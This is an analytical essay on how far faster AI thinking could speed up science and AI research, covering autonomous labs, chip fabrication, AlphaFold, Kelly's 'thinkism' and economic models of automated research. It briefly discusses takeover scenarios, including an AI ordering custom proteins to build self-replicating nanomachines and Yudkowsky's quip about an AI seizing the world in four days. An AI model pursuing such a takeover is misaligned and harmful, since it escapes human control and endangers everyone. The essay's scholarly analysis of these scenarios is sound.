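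The enhancement factors in the literature differ by more than a hundredfold, but they consistently peak at 10 to 20 experiments per dimension, where a dimension is one quantity the laboratory can adjust, such as temperature. For a recipe with five adjustable ingredients, the advantage over the reference strategy would be greatest after 50 to 100 experiments. This is probably because the program has too little data to choose well at first, and later the reference strategy has found good recipes too.

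Running fewer experiments can take more calendar time. In the example with a factor of 6, the program needs 10 experiments instead of 60 random ones, but it may have to see each result before choosing the next experiment. If each experiment takes a day, the program finishes in 10 days, while a laboratory with enough equipment could run all 60 random experiments at once and finish in one day.

A project by OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks relied heavily on such parallel testing. In *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, Smith, Wong and colleagues describe how the language model GPT-5 designed mixtures for making proteins without living cells. The mixtures contain protein-making machinery from broken-open bacteria, DNA for the desired protein and many chemicals. Robots in Boston prepared them on plastic plates with 384 small wells, each plate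 holding 78 mixtures in four copies. The robots kept the plates warm, usually for 20 hours, and measured how much protein had formed. GPT-5 received the results and designed the next round.

Six rounds of experiments took six months and tested 29,527 different mixtures on 480 plates. The whole project tested more than 36,000 mixtures on more than 580 plates. The best recipe produced a standard test protein for $422 per gram, 40 per cent less than the previous best of $698. OpenAI's *GPT-5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) notes that the result covers only one protein and one production system. When the group tried one of the new recipes on twelve other proteins, a sensitive test detected nine of them.

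A round lasted 30 days on average. The first three took about 40 days each, and the last three about 20. Six incubations of 20 hours take only five days. The real total was higher, since the robots may not have incubated all of a round's plates at once (the last round had 128), but growth time alone can't explain six months. Incubation times also varied. When the laboratory was busy, plates sometimes stayed in the incubator for up to 30 hours, and some sets had only six hours in a different machine that shook them.

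Smith and colleagues do not say how the rest of each round was spent, but they describe a lot of human work. Staff loaded and unloaded the chemicals, changed several solutions that the robots could not dispense accurately, and bought ingredients that GPT-5 had suggested. They also wrote the robots' protocols and manually ran the small-tube tests that produced the $422 figure. Even if GPT-5 had needed a full day to analyse the results and design the next plates, an infinitely fast model would have shortened a 20-day round by only one day.

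The project is also weak evidence for how much of the gain came from the model's reasoning. Performance jumped in the fourth round, when GPT-5 gained access to the internet and to a paper describing the previous best recipe. The staff had also just improved the DNA and the bacterial extract. Buntz (2026), in *A team of scientists and GPT-5 beat a protein cost benchmark*, cautions against crediting AI alone. The robots clearly provided scale, with thousands of mixtures in each round.

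Robots also tend to miss problems they haven't been programmed to look for. McCarty quotes the biologist Sam Rodriques, whose laboratory spent six months finding out that a project kept failing because a chemical was leaking from a rubber gasket and interfering with a reaction. A robot could have repeated the failed experiment many times without detecting the oily residue in the dish.

### Chips and aircraft

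The speed explosion also depends on a physical process, because factories have to make the new chips. An advanced chip typically takes around three months to make. The factory builds it up layer by layer on a silicon disc called a wafer, in hundreds of steps that must happen in order. More machines let a factory process more wafers at once, but each wafer still has to go through every step. Wafers spend some of that time queueing for machines, so a factory can speed up an urgent batch by making others wait.

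If manufacturing took three months of the original argument's two-year design cycle, the cycle could become at most eight times faster, even if design took no time. Building a new factory takes much longer. The Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC started work on its first advanced plant in Arizona in 2021 and began volume production there in late 2024. If a new generation of chips needed a new plant, construction alone could take longer than the two-year cycle.

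Aircraft face similar delays, with more of them outside the factory. Duraisamy lists thousands of hours of physical tests, new supply chains and production lines, and retraining for pilots. In pure mathematics, a researcher can check some proofs in milliseconds. Duraisamy gives no figure for medicines or materials, but expects a drug candidate designed in hours would still need years of testing. The table compares his estimates for mathematics and aviation with the examples above.

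| Field or project | Share that could shrink to nothing | Maximum overall speed-up | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pure mathematics | 90% | 10 | Duraisamy's estimate |
| Commercial aviation | 30% | 1.4 | Duraisamy's estimate |
| Rentosertib | 21–23% | 1.3 | Assumes two years of design |
| One 20-day round of protein experiments | 5% | 1.05 | Assumes one day of design |

Besides thinking time, Duraisamy's shares include routine work, such as cleaning data and writing simple code, and some of the work of experiments and checking, so the share for thought alone would be lower. They describe whole fields, while the last two rows describe single projects. He adds that the shares could change if AI passed some threshold and produced tools that sped up the physical work, but he still rules out a tenfold speed-up in aviation.

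## Whether more thought can replace experiments and waiting

Duraisamy's ceilings, like the one on the 100-day project, assume that a faster thinker still needs the same experiments. If extra thought could make some of them unnecessary, or find quicker ones, the ceilings would rise. Writers on AI have argued since at least 2008 about how much experimental time this could save.

### Kelly's "thinkism"

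Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired* magazine, uses the word "thinkism" for the belief that intelligence alone can solve problems. He first criticized it in *Thinkism*, a late 2008 post on his blog, The Technium. He was answering a scenario in which an AI becomes smarter than people, orders custom proteins from online laboratories, and within days has microscopic machines that can build better machines.

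Kelly agrees that machines could become smarter than people and would speed up science, but he argues that experiments would still take calendar time. Nobody can discover how cells age just by reading everything written about them, because the necessary data don't exist yet, and collecting them from living things takes days, months or years. Physicists a thousand times smarter would learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider. A computer model of a cell can run as fast as the computer allows, but researchers still have to test it against cells that live at their usual pace. A shorter version of the essay, The Technium's *The Thinkism Fallacy*, adds that persistence and imagination often matter more in science than raw intelligence.

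A reply called *Think Twice* (2013) points to inventions that needed no new data. The ancient Egyptians, Greeks and Romans had the technology to make hot-air balloons, but the first known flight was in 1783, perhaps because nobody had thought of the idea. *Think Twice* also suggests that a higher intelligence might learn from ten experiments what a lesser one learns from a thousand. It gives no evidence for that ratio, and the comparison is about better minds rather than faster ones. But it does expose a gap in Kelly's argument, which shows that each experiment takes time but not how many experiments a very capable thinker would need.

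### Yudkowsky on the returns to speed

In his 2013 paper, Yudkowsky starts by accepting part of the objection, that some sciences have to wait for equipment. High-energy physics needs particle accelerators, and parts of astronomy need space telescopes. He writes that if every astronomer thought twice as fast, they would just be twice as frustrated about telescope time. Pure mathematics is at the other extreme, limited almost entirely by how fast mathematicians think.

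He then argues that instruments do not limit most research. Most laboratories shut down overnight because their researchers need sleep, so researchers who never slept would speed up the work. Particle accelerators are an exception, because physicists have booked every minute of their time.

If thinking became much faster, instruments would become the bottleneck in more fields. Yudkowsky expects that investment would then move to faster instruments, which there has been little reason to build while slow human brains set the pace. But he also notes that building new instruments takes a long time compared with rewriting a program. He compares this delay to the late-arriving neutrons that keep the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor slow enough to control. A self-improving AI might similarly have to wait for equipment.

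Yudkowsky replies that a fast AI would work hard to avoid waiting. He compares it to a whole high-speed civilisation locked in a box with a slow internet connection, and thinks people are wrong to imagine a single quick mind trapped in a statue. The civilisation would draw every possible inference from its data and look for the quickest route to faster ways of acting. In a footnote, he jokes about an AI that takes over the world in four days and complains that it had to wait 20,000 subjective years for its proteins to arrive. Such an AI would think almost two million times faster than a person.

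The joke works because the AI needs only one delivery. Yudkowsky mentions laboratories that deliver within 72 hours. If the AI needed 100 deliveries and had to use the results of each to design the next, then at 72 hours each they would take about ten months, however fast the AI thought.

Yudkowsky concludes that returns on hardware speed will probably not be a key ongoing factor in an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems repeatedly improve themselves. He expects more from better algorithms than from hardware, and he expects an AI to spread onto existing computers rather than wait for factories to make faster ones. He still thinks that AI will at some stage think extremely fast, and that the time it then spends waiting for the physical world may not seem very long to humans.

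### Why a laboratory closes at night

The argument from closed laboratories supports a weaker conclusion than Yudkowsky draws from it. If a laboratory stops when its staff go home, then staff time limits its work. But staff spend some of that time moving liquids, feeding cells and loading machines, and faster thinking would not speed up those tasks.

Laboratories may also close at night because of money. They could hire a night shift, as many factories do, but the budget may not cover one, or the instruments may be cheap enough to leave idle. Another possible reason is that safety rules forbid people to work alone. Some work continues after a laboratory closes. A biologist who starts a 16-hour culture at five in the afternoon loses almost no time by going home to sleep. Similarly, the protein mixtures in the Ginkgo project needed about 20 hours in an incubator whether or not anyone was there.

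Never closing a laboratory could bring only a small gain in any case, since one that now works eight hours a day could do at most three times as much. Later in the paper, Yudkowsky himself describes the loss from not working around the clock as a small whole-number factor.

Better evidence for his view comes from the time after an experiment. Hill and Stein (2026), in *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*, report that researchers who determine the shapes of proteins took a median of 11 months from collecting the experimental data to depositing the finished structure in a public database. The main measurement is over before this period begins, so faster analysis could shorten it. But the 11 months may also include further experiments, work on other projects and slow writing, and Hill and Stein don't break them down.

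### Six substitutes for waiting

*Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, in the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, accepts that a civilisation thinking a thousand times faster than humanity would not necessarily produce technology a thousand times faster. But it argues that thought can replace a good deal of experimenting, and it lists six ways of doing so, all of which people already use despite their drawbacks.

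The easiest way to avoid a new experiment is to find the answer in existing data, as Einstein did when he explained an old anomaly in the orbit of Mercury. But other people collected those data to answer their own questions. Yudkowsky notes that, in some formal models, a learner who can choose the questions learns at a fundamentally different rate from one who cannot. The manufacturer in the preservative example needed only 20 well-chosen tests, but would have needed something like a million results from old records of randomly chosen doses to narrow the range as far.

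Researchers can also look for a faster test. Trials of saquinavir, the first drug of its kind against HIV, measured the amount of virus in patients' blood, which falls much sooner than the number of deaths. Regulators also sped up their reviews, and according to Hill and Stein the drug took six years to develop instead of the usual 10 to 15. But a quick measure may not match the outcome that matters. In a large trial in the late 1980s, drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats after a heart attack made patients more likely to die.

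Running many weak tests at once is routine in drug discovery. *Think Twice* describes a machine that tests 1,536 compounds at the same time, using 23 billionths of a litre of each. Many of the apparent successes are false, so chemists have to recheck them with slower tests. Even a true success in a tiny well doesn't show what the compound would do in a body.

Combining tests reduces the number needed but makes the results harder to interpret, so it suits an AI system with plenty of computing power. In 2020, researchers in Israel mixed samples from 384 people into 48 pools for coronavirus testing, putting each person's sample into several pools. A program then identified the infected people based on which pools tested positive. This took an eighth as many tests as testing everyone separately, but it worked only when no more than about five of the 384 people carried the virus. With more carriers,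 too many pools would have tested positive for the program to work out who was infected.

The fastest apparatus usually costs the most. Cryo-electron microscopy, which takes pictures of frozen proteins with a beam of electrons, has sped up work on many large proteins because researchers don't have to grow crystals first. But the microscopes cost millions of dollars, and their pictures didn't become sharp enough to compete with the older crystal-based method until the 2010s. The supplement describes hypothetical apparatus that would be much faster, such as a bacterium that makes drugs in response to radio signals from an AI, but someone would first have to develop it with ordinary laboratory equipment.

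Sometimes a designer can skip a test by building something that works whatever the result would have been. The supplement's example is the satellite navigation system GPS. Clocks in orbit run at a different rate from clocks on the ground, and a test satellite launched in 1977 had a correction for this that engineers could switch on. They let the clock run uncorrected for about 20 days, found that Einstein's prediction was right to within about one per cent, and turned the correction on. The supplement incorrectly reports that the satellites carried two clocks, one programmed with Einstein's theory and one without. A switch was enough because there were only two likely answers. A design that depended on ten independent yes-or-no questions would have to cope with 1,024 combinations.

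People already think more when tests cost more. As the supplement points out, software engineers release a program, see what breaks and fix it, while the builders of a space probe spend years getting it right before launch. This shows that thought can replace some tests, but not all of them, since probes still fail in ways that nobody foresaw.

### The Human Genome Project

The supplement presents the Human Genome Project, which worked out the sequence of chemical letters in human DNA, as an example of people finding and removing one bottleneck after another. The supplement's totals are correct. The project began in 1990 and was planned to take 15 years and cost $3 billion. It ended in 2003, about two years early and $300 million under budget.

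The supplement adds that most of the genome was mapped in the project's last two years, but the project did most of its sequencing earlier, in little more than a year before it announced a rough draft in June 2000. It spent its remaining years filling gaps and correcting errors. About 8 per cent of the genome was still missing when the project ended, and researchers did not complete it until 2022.

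Finishing in 13 years instead of 15 is a speed-up of only about 1.15 times. That figure understates how much the methods improved, because the original plan already counted on better ones. But the fast year came after most of a decade spent mapping the genome, developing machines and training staff. Money also helped, as did competition from 1998 onward with Celera, a private company. The project is good evidence that people can speed up experiments by working on whatever is slowest, but it provides little evidence of how much time faster thinking alone would have saved.

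### General relativity

Einstein completed his general theory of relativity in November 1915, and astronomers tested it on new data three and a half years later, in May 1919. They photographed stars near the Sun during a total eclipse and found that the Sun's gravity had bent the starlight. The supplement gives the wait as eight years and says it did not hold up science, but eight years before the test, in 1911, Einstein's theory was unfinished and predicted only half the correct bending. A German expedition set out to test that earlier prediction at an eclipse in 1914, but the First World War broke out and Russia interned the astronomers. Had they succeeded, they would have found the prediction to be wrong.

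The correct dates partly support the supplement's argument. Einstein was still thinking for more than half of the eight years, so faster thought might have produced the theory sooner. The supplement is also right that he had strong evidence before the eclipse. Mercury's orbit turns about a hundredth of a degree per century faster than Newton's theory predicts, and Einstein's finished theory accounted for the difference.

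But the Mercury data took generations of observation to collect, and for decades they also fitted another explanation. In 1859 the astronomer Urbain Le Verrier proposed that an unseen planet was pulling on Mercury. The idea was reasonable, since he had used the same kind of argument to help discover Neptune in 1846. A faster thinker in 1860 could have considered both a new planet and a new theory of gravity, but would have needed telescopes to rule out the planet.

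The supplement also suggests quicker tests, such as comparing clocks on satellites, which would take less than a day for a civilisation that already had spaceflight. Nobody had spaceflight in 1915, and the first satellite was not launched until 1957, so the faster test depended on apparatus that took decades to develop.

### Protein structure and AlphaFold

Yudkowsky wrote in his 2013 paper that if protein structure prediction "can be solved as a purely cognitive problem", then molecular nanotechnology (machines that build things molecule by molecule) would probably follow very soon. He presented this as one step in an argument, but he also called it one of several seemingly clear paths from thought to fast equipment. Later events have partly tested his claim.

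A protein is a chain of small molecules called amino acids that folds into a shape, which largely determines what the protein does. Finding the shape by experiment takes months or years and can cost $100,000 or more, according to Hill and Stein. Since 1994, a regular contest has compared computer predictions with experimental results that are not yet public. The organisers treat a score of 90 out of 100 as being as accurate as an experimental result. Until 2016, the winners' average rarely exceeded 40. In 2020, AlphaFold2, an AI system from Google DeepMind, averaged nearly 90 and passed 90 on most of the proteins, according to *AlphaFold two years on* (2024). By July 2022, DeepMind had published predictions for more than 200 million proteins.

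AlphaFold is probably the best example of a computer doing what had seemed to require an experiment. It also reused old data, learning from protein structures that researchers had found by experiment. They have deposited about 130,000 different structures since the early 1970s, which would have cost about $13 billion at $100,000 each.

Even so, researchers kept doing the experiments. Hill and Stein counted the structures deposited between 2017 and early 2024 and found no decline after July 2021, when the first large set of predictions became public. More than 60 per cent of the latest structures used data collected after that date, so researchers were not just finishing old projects.

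Researchers did change how they worked. In X-ray crystallography, the most common method, they fire X-rays at a crystal of the protein and deduce its shape from the resulting pattern. This is much easier if they can start from a similar, known shape. Unusual proteins often had none, but an AlphaFold prediction can now serve as one. Among proteins with no measurable similarity to any earlier one, the share that researchers solved using a starting shape rose by 21 percentage points, from just under half.

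Ampudia Vicente and Richardson (2025), in *AI in Science*, found that researchers who build on AlphaFold deposit 45 to 49 per cent more experimental structures than a comparison group in structural biology. This is hard to reconcile with the flat total unless researchers who were already productive were more likely to adopt AlphaFold, as another study cited by Hill and Stein suggests. Ampudia Vicente and Richardson tried to correct for such differences but describe their result as an association. Neither study found that predictions had replaced experiments.

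One reason researchers still run experiments is that AlphaFold's predictions are not good enough for every purpose. About 10 per cent of the amino acids that AlphaFold places with very high confidence are clearly in the wrong position, according to an analysis that Hill and Stein cite. AlphaFold also usually predicts a protein's default shape, while a researcher may need to know how that shape changes when a drug attaches to it. Another possible reason is that specialists prefer to keep doing the work they trained for, even where a prediction would do.

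AlphaFold's effects on other research are mixed. Hill and Stein found that basic research on proteins with no earlier structure grew by 15 to 40 per cent relative to research on proteins that already had one. For example, the biochemist Andrea Pauli wanted to know how a protein on zebrafish eggs recognises sperm. AlphaFold helped her group to guess that three sperm proteins join together to make this possible, and the group then confirmed the guess with experiments. But Hill and Stein found no increase in early drug research on proteins with newly predicted structures in the first three years. Their estimates are noisy, and drug companies keep much of this work private.

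Almost six years after AlphaFold's success, nobody has built the molecular machines that Yudkowsky had in mind. A defender could reply that he was imagining a general AI, far more capable than people, that would solve protein structure on the way to solving many other problems. AlphaFold does one task and leaves the rest to scientists working at human speed. Predicting the shape of a natural protein is also easier than designing a new one that does a job, though protein design has made progress too. A few years may also be too little time to build such machines.

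These are fair points, and AlphaFold can't show what a much more capable system would do. But the original claim was that the rest would come quickly once structure prediction was solved. That problem is now largely solved, and researchers still have to find out what proteins do, how they move and how they affect one another in a cell. So far they have mostly done this by experiment.

### What extra speed cannot supply

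Faster thinking doesn't help when the available evidence fits several theories. In his 2008 story *That Alien Message*, Yudkowsky imagines humanity decoding a very slow transmission from space, to show how much a fast civilisation could infer from very little data. He claims that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would be considering general relativity as a hypothesis by the third frame.

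A computational physicist who writes under the name titotal disputes this. Three frames may show that an apple accelerates downwards, but they don't show that masses attract each other. Two apples half a metre apart would each move about a billionth of a metre towards the other in ten seconds, far less than a breeze would move them. The frames would fit Newton's theory, but they would fit equally well with a floor that pulls on everything with a constant force, or a camera inside an accelerating spaceship. The pictures could also be fake. The ones titotal uses, of an apple and some grass, are computer graphics made by programs that contained neither Newton's law of gravity nor Einstein's.

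Yudkowsky claimed only that the AI would have the right theory on its list of possible theories, which titotal's examples don't rule out. But the list is of little use until an observation favours one theory over the others, and making that observation can require special equipment. Henry Cavendish measured the gravitational attraction between metal balls in the 1790s with apparatus built for that purpose and shielded from the slightest draught. titotal accepts that an AI could work out the laws of physics from the same experiments much faster than people did, but not that it could do so without them.

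Chaotic systems set another limit. If a forecast's error doubles every day, predicting one year ahead would require an initial measurement accurate to about one part in 10¹¹⁰, which no instrument could come close to achieving. A faster computer would finish the forecast sooner, but the forecast wouldn't stay accurate any further into the future. Averages are often easier to predict, which is why meteorologists can say that next July will be warmer than next January without knowing the weather on any particular day.

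Some calculations are too large even when the laws and the starting conditions are known exactly. In principle, one equation of quantum mechanics determines the properties of any material. To solve it directly for the 28 electrons in the smallest unit of table salt, a computer could divide space into a grid with ten points in each direction, so that each electron has 1,000 possible positions. It would have to store a value for every combination of positions. That is 10⁸⁴ values, which is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Each additional electron multiplies the number of values by 1,000, so a computer a million times more powerful could handle only two more electrons.

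Physicists get around this with approximations. For a common type whose computing time grows with the cube of the number of electrons, a computer a million times faster could handle 100 times as many electrons in the same time. But the simplest of these approximations often underestimate the band gap, which determines how a semiconductor conducts electricity, by half or more. Quantum computers may eventually do some of these calculations much more efficiently. For now, a physicist who needs an accurate value for a new material usually has to make a sample and measure it.

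## AI research: ideas, experiments and computing power

Most AI experiments are programs that train or test a model, so researchers seldom have to wait for cells to grow or parts to ship. But a large training run takes weeks and ties up scarce chips, and smaller runs don't always predict its results. For these reasons, AI research is the most disputed case of whether faster thinking speeds up progress.

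Suppose a researcher runs ten experiments in a row, each building on the last. Each takes three days to plan and code and one day to run, so the project lasts 40 days. A researcher who thinks 30 times faster finishes in 11 days, because the experiments still take ten days to run. If the experiments also ran 30 times faster, the project would take 32 hours. A faster chip would not speed up a biologist's experiments in this way. Even in AI research, faster hardware doesn't always speed up both the thinking and the experiments, since a chip built to generate tokens quickly does not necessarily train models any faster.

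Most of the debate is about what would happen if a company gained researchers who were faster, more numerous and often more able, while its chips and its experiment compute (the computing power for trial training runs and tests) stayed on their existing trends.

### Slow corporations

In 2025 the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, with the forecaster Eli Lifland, imagined three companies that use the same total amount of computing but have different amounts of time and numbers of staff.

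| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working time | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Staff, relative to NormalCorp | 0.2 | 1 | 50 |
| Ability of staff | Nobody above the median | As at a leading AI company | All world-class |

AutomatedCorp is a hypothetical company whose AI researchers work 50 times faster than people, so they fit 50 years of work into one. Greenblatt guesses that NormalCorp would need at most about a tenth of its year to match everything SlowCorp achieves with less time and weaker staff. If those disadvantages slow progress that much, he argues, having more time and better staff should speed it up by a similar factor. AutomatedCorp should then progress at least ten times as fast as NormalCorp, and his best guess is 20 times.

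Thinking speed accounts for only part of the factor of 50. Working around the clock contributes a factor of three, and some of the rest comes from easier coordination and from handing simple tasks to weaker models. Thinking itself is therefore at most about 17 times faster.

Several readers doubted that the two comparisons mirror each other. One pointed out that AI companies have adapted their methods to the present mix of people and chips. SlowCorp would have 625,000 H100 chips per researcher and could not finish an ordinary large training run in the week it has. An industry that had always worked under such limits would have learned to train models in a day and automate far more of its testing, so slow staff would hold it back less. The comparison therefore exaggerates the value of speed by placing a company in conditions it has not adapted to.

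Another reader suspected that 1,000 research groups would find the same 20 insights 50 times over, and thought a tenfold speed-up was more likely than a twentyfold one. The reply was that even a harsh penalty for parallel work, with 50 times the staff worth only about five times as much, would not reduce the gain from speed.

Greenblatt's argument works well against the view that extra speed stops helping at about the human level. He imagines aliens who think 50 times more slowly than people and who could conclude, by the same reasoning, that thinking at human speed would hardly help them. But the thought experiment doesn't show how much extra speed would help. The figure of 20 rests on a guess about SlowCorp, which nobody has observed. AutomatedCorp also faces waits that SlowCorp does not, because its researchers would experience a month-long training run as about four years.

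### Five researchers' estimates

Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports interviews about a similar scenario with five current or former employees of leading AI companies. In March 2024, the interviewers asked them to imagine that 30 digital copies replaced each employee, with the same skills but thinking 30 times faster, for 900 times as much thought in total. Computing power for experiments would keep growing at its recent rate, and there would be enough extra to run the copies.

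| Researcher | Speed-up of one past project | Speed-up of overall progress |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 for 3 years' worth of progress; 2–2.5 for 10; 3 for 30 |
| 2 | 2–10 | 3.3 for 5 years' worth |
| 3 | 8–11, possibly much more | 20 for 60 years' worth |
| 4 | 10 | 10 for 3 years' worth; 2.5–3.3 for 10 |
| 5 | No estimate | 3 for 3 years' worth; 5–10 for 10 |

Even the most optimistic estimate is a small fraction of 900. Most of the five said the main constraint was how long experiments take to run, and one said researchers already had to wait for chips. They expected small experiments to gain most, since writing the code usually takes longer than running it. But some methods work only on large models. Training on people's ratings of answers, for example, works on GPT-3 and GPT-4 but might not have improved GPT-1 or GPT-2, so a thousand tests on the smaller models could have led researchers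 to discard it.

The five researchers disagreed most about how much good judgement could speed up a project. Researcher 5 thought that better allocation of staff and chips would speed it up by 5 per cent, while researcher 3 suggested a factor of 10 to 100 but was very uncertain. They also disagreed about whether the gain would last. Over a longer stretch of progress, researcher 4's estimate falls from a factor of 10 to about 3, while the estimates of researchers 1 and 5 rise. One interviewee expected improvements to become harder to find once the easy ones had been found. Another expected a change of approach as large as the invention of the transformer, the design behind current language models, and thought it would make exploration more valuable.

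The interviewers found the five researchers through professional contacts and believe the group represents researchers who expect fairly rapid progress. The interviews took place before coding agents were in wide use, so none of the five had much experience working with them.

### How well thought replaces computing power

Economists measure how easily one input makes up for a shortage of another with the elasticity of substitution. Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, used a standard formula built on it to examine the claim that a shortage of computing power would hold back automated AI research:

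Y = (½C^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

Here Y is the pace of progress in AI software, C is experiment compute and L is the amount of thought. All three start at 1. The number ρ (rho) sets how easily one input can replace the other, and the elasticity of substitution equals 1/(1−ρ). If ρ is 1, the inputs add up, so more of one can make up for less of the other. As ρ approaches 0, the formula becomes the square root of C × L, so more thought always helps but by less and less. If ρ is negative, the inputs are complements, like planes and pilots, and a fixed amount of computing power puts a ceiling on the pace.

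With ρ = −0.2 and the 900-fold increase in thought from the interviews, C stays at 1 and L^ρ is 900 to the power −0.2, or about 0.26. The average of 1 and 0.26 is 0.63, and raising that to the power −5 gives a pace of about 10. As thought increases without limit, L^ρ approaches zero, the average approaches one half, and the pace approaches 2⁵, or 32, which no number of researchers, however fast, could exceed without more computing power.

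With ρ = −1, the formula becomes Y = 1/(½ + ½/L), which is Amdahl's law for a job that is half thinking. Amdahl's law is thus a special case of a more general rule, in which thinking can partly make up for missing computing power.

| ρ | Elasticity | Pace with 30× thought | Pace with 900× thought | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 5.5 | 30 | None |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 4.1 | 10 | 32 |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 3.2 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
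| −1 | 0.5 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 2 |

Estimates from other parts of the economy range from −1.2 to −0.15, according to Davidson, which puts the ceiling between about 2 and 100. Researchers at Epoch AI, an organisation that studies trends in AI, favoured a value near −0.4, taken from a study of American factories, and concluded that a burst of progress driven by software alone would soon end. Davidson objects that factories have never increased one input a thousandfold while holding the other fixed, so their data are weak evidence about such a case. He thinks a value between −0.2 and 0 is most likely, and that where it falls in this range hardly matters early on. By his own formula, though, 900 times as much thought already gives a tenfold speed-up at −0.2 and a thirtyfold speed-up at 0.

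One of Davidson's readers objected to the formula itself. Computing power for AI experiments has grown about a hundred-million-fold since 2012, while the number of researchers has grown perhaps a thousand- to ten-thousandfold. If the two were strong complements, researchers should by now be so scarce relative to computing power that extra chips are useless, yet AI companies still compete for both. Davidson accepted this as a good argument against the simple version of the formula. But he suggested that the relevant input may be the number of experiments near the size of a leading model, such as those using a hundredth of its training compute. Leading models have grown along with the supply of chips, so that number may hardly have changed.

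Better software can also let researchers do more with a fixed supply of chips. If a new algorithm halves the computing needed to train a model of a given ability, researchers can run twice as many experiments at that level.

### Evidence from company spending

The economists Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure the elasticity from what AI companies buy. The elasticity is the percentage change in the ratio of computing to staff for each 1 per cent change in their relative price. Whitfill and Wu gathered figures on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek for years between 2014 and 2024, when computing became much cheaper relative to staff. Companies should respond by buying far more computing per employee if thought and computing power easily replace each other, but the ratio should change little if the two are complements.

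The estimated elasticity of substitution is 2.58 when the input is raw computing power, which would mean that thought could largely make up for a shortage of chips. The estimate is −0.10 when the input is the number of near-frontier experiments. A negative elasticity makes no sense in this model, but the margin of error includes zero, at which extra thought would achieve nothing without more large experiments.

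The results conflict because the price of a unit of computing fell while the price of an experiment near the size of a leading model rose. As computing got cheaper, companies bought much more of it per employee, as they would if it were a good substitute for staff. The large experiments became more expensive because leading models grew faster than computing got cheaper. Companies treated these experiments as essential, spending more to keep running them instead of replacing them with staff.

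Whitfill and Wu prefer the second version but put limited trust in it. They had no yearly figures for research computing, so they assumed, based on one report about OpenAI in 2024, that it was always the same multiple of training computing. This nearly amounts to assuming that the number of near-frontier experiments never changed, but the second version depends on tracking changes in that number.

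The spending data also don't directly measure the effect of speed, because a company could hire more engineers, or try to hire better ones, but not engineers who thought 50 times faster.

### Copies and speed

Doubling a factory's workers, machines and materials can at least double its output, because the owner can build a second factory like the first. Trammell (2026) points out in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that doubling the inputs to research may not double its output, because a second team that repeats the first team's discovery adds almost nothing. Extra researchers help only if they can divide the problem, work on different parts at the same time and combine the results. A single faster researcher can do the steps in order without dividing the work.

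Trammell considers a factory that makes robots. No matter how many engineers work on it, they won't double the factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they have to find improvements, install them and test them, probably over several rounds. He uses the term "parallelization technology" for whatever lets more researchers work usefully at once, such as an accurate simulator of the production line or software that coordinates a team of AI agents.

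He sees two limits on parallel work in AI research. One is the sequential computation inside each experiment, which only something like faster chips can shorten, as with the updates in training. The other is coordination, because a million researchers have to avoid duplicating plans, learn from one another's results and decide who works on what.

Automated researchers should be easier to coordinate than people. New copies can start with the same knowledge, without years of education, and can share code and experiment records. Trammell expects this to bring a large one-time jump in how many researchers can work together. But copies of one model also share its blind spots. He suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr. He expects that developers will eventually be able to make AI teams more varied.

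Forethought has put numbers on the difference between copies and speed. The model in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) can be written, for a fixed amount of computing power, as

pace of software progress = (copies^0.6 × speed)^0.5

The power of 0.6 is the penalty for working in parallel. The power of 0.5 applies to all thought, because experiments matter as much as thinking in this model. Thirty copies of each researcher multiply the pace by 2.8, thinking 30 times faster multiplies it by 5.5, and the two together multiply it by 15. The pace would rise 30-fold if the whole 900-fold increase came from speed, and less than eightfold if it all came from copies.

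The formula probably overstates the gain from extreme speed because it sets no upper limit. In the project with ten successive experiments, even infinitely fast thinking could speed up the work at most fourfold if each experiment still took a day to run. Forethought compares this result with several other estimates and settles on an initial speed-up in software progress of 2 to 32 times, with a median of 8.

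Nobody has measured the penalty for AI researchers. Trammell proposes giving larger and larger groups of agents the same problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, and measuring how much each group achieves in a fixed time. This would show at what point extra agents mostly duplicate one another's work.

### The exchange over AI 2027

*AI 2027*, a 2025 forecast by Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and others, assumes much larger speed-ups. It estimates how long human researchers would take to get from one milestone to the next without extra computing power, and how much AI would shorten that work. The table gives its median figures, and the last column shows the result if the speed-up reached at the start of each stage stays the same throughout that stage.

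| Milestone | Speed-up of AI research | Years to the next milestone, humans only | Years at that speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | 5 | 3.4 | 0.7 |
| Superhuman AI researcher | 25 | 19 | 0.8 |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | 250 | 95 | 0.4 |
| Artificial superintelligence | 2,000 | – | – |

In *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law*, the software engineer Steve Newman argued that shrinking more than a century of human work to less than two years requires nearly every part of the work to get faster. Developing a model includes collecting and cleaning data, designing tests, managing training runs and checking safety, as well as running experiments. Suppose there are 200 such activities, each taking at least 0.1 per cent of the effort, and AI hardly helps with ten of them. Those ten take at least 1 per cent of the effort, so the work as a whole can become at most 100 times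 faster.

The forecasters had already answered a simpler form of the objection. They argued that even if carrying out experiments takes half of researchers' time and gets no faster, AI could more than double the pace of progress by choosing much better experiments. Newman accepted that this could happen but doubted that better choices would make up for every slow activity. He also expected AI to become good at carrying out experiments before it became good at choosing them.

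Greenblatt replied that Newman had misread the milestones. By definition, a superhuman AI researcher does everything at least as well as the best human researcher, including any bottleneck task, and about 30 times faster. The ten activities that Newman considered hard to speed up would then also go 30 times faster, and his ceiling of 100 would become 3,000. Any remaining limit would have to come from computing power. Greenblatt thought that better judgement and flawless execution might make a fixed amount of computing power more than 100 times as useful, because the median employee at an AI company probably uses it a tenth as effectively as the best one, and he saw no sign of the gains levelling off.

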